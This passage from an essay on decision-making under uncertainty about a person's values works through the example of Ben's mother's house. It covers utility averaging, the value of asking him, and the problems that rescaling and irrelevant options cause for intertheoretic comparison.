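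Averaging avoids both problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar method for people who think that one of two hard-to-rank options must be better but don't know which. They can give each possibility a probability and maximise expected utility as usual. In Ben's case this favours selling to the cousin, though that is not the best option on either account of his values. Like drug A, selling to the cousin is a safe choice for somebody who can't tell which of two riskier choices is right.

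The investigator could also ask Ben first. If his answer were certain to be correct, the investigator could then choose an option worth 100 either way. Asking would therefore be worthwhile if it cost less than 100 − 76 = 24, perhaps in delay or distress. A less reliable answer is worth less. Suppose Ben answers correctly four times in five, and the investigator keeps the house if he says he loves it and rents the cottage if he says he wants the gatherings. The average is then

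0.6 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0) + 0.4 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20) = 81.6

so asking is worth only 5.6. If Ben has no settled preference, asking might lead him to form one on the spot, and the investigator should not treat the answer as a discovery.

Averaging has its own serious problem. The numbers in each column show how Ben would compare the three options if that account were true, but nothing fixes the size of a unit in one column relative to the other. Multiplying every utility in the second column by 10 would not change Ben's choices under that account. But the averages would become 140 for keeping the house, 328 for the cousin and 400 for the developer, so the investigator should now sell to the developer.

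A common solution is to score the worst option on each account 0 and the best 100. The first column stays as it is, and the second becomes 0, 62.5 and 100. The averages are then 60, 73 and 40, which favours the cousin again. However, this assumes that Ben has as much at stake on one account as on the other. He might love the house passionately if he loves it at all, but want the gatherings only mildly.

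The result can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the developer offers to take the house with all their mother's belongings still inside and destroy them. If Ben loves the house, this would be horrible for him, with a utility of −900 on the original scale. If he only wants the gatherings, he would hardly mind. Rescaling to include this offer compresses the other three utilities in the first column into the range from 90 to 100. The averages become 60 for keeping the house, 83.8 for the cousin and 94 for selling to the developer without the belongings, which changes what the investigator should do for Ben.

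Evidence other than Ben's choices, such as how upset he was when he first heard that Anna wanted to sell, might help determine the scales. The investigator could also avoid the problem by asking him to rank the three options directly, because a reliable ranking shows which one he wants most without comparing the columns.
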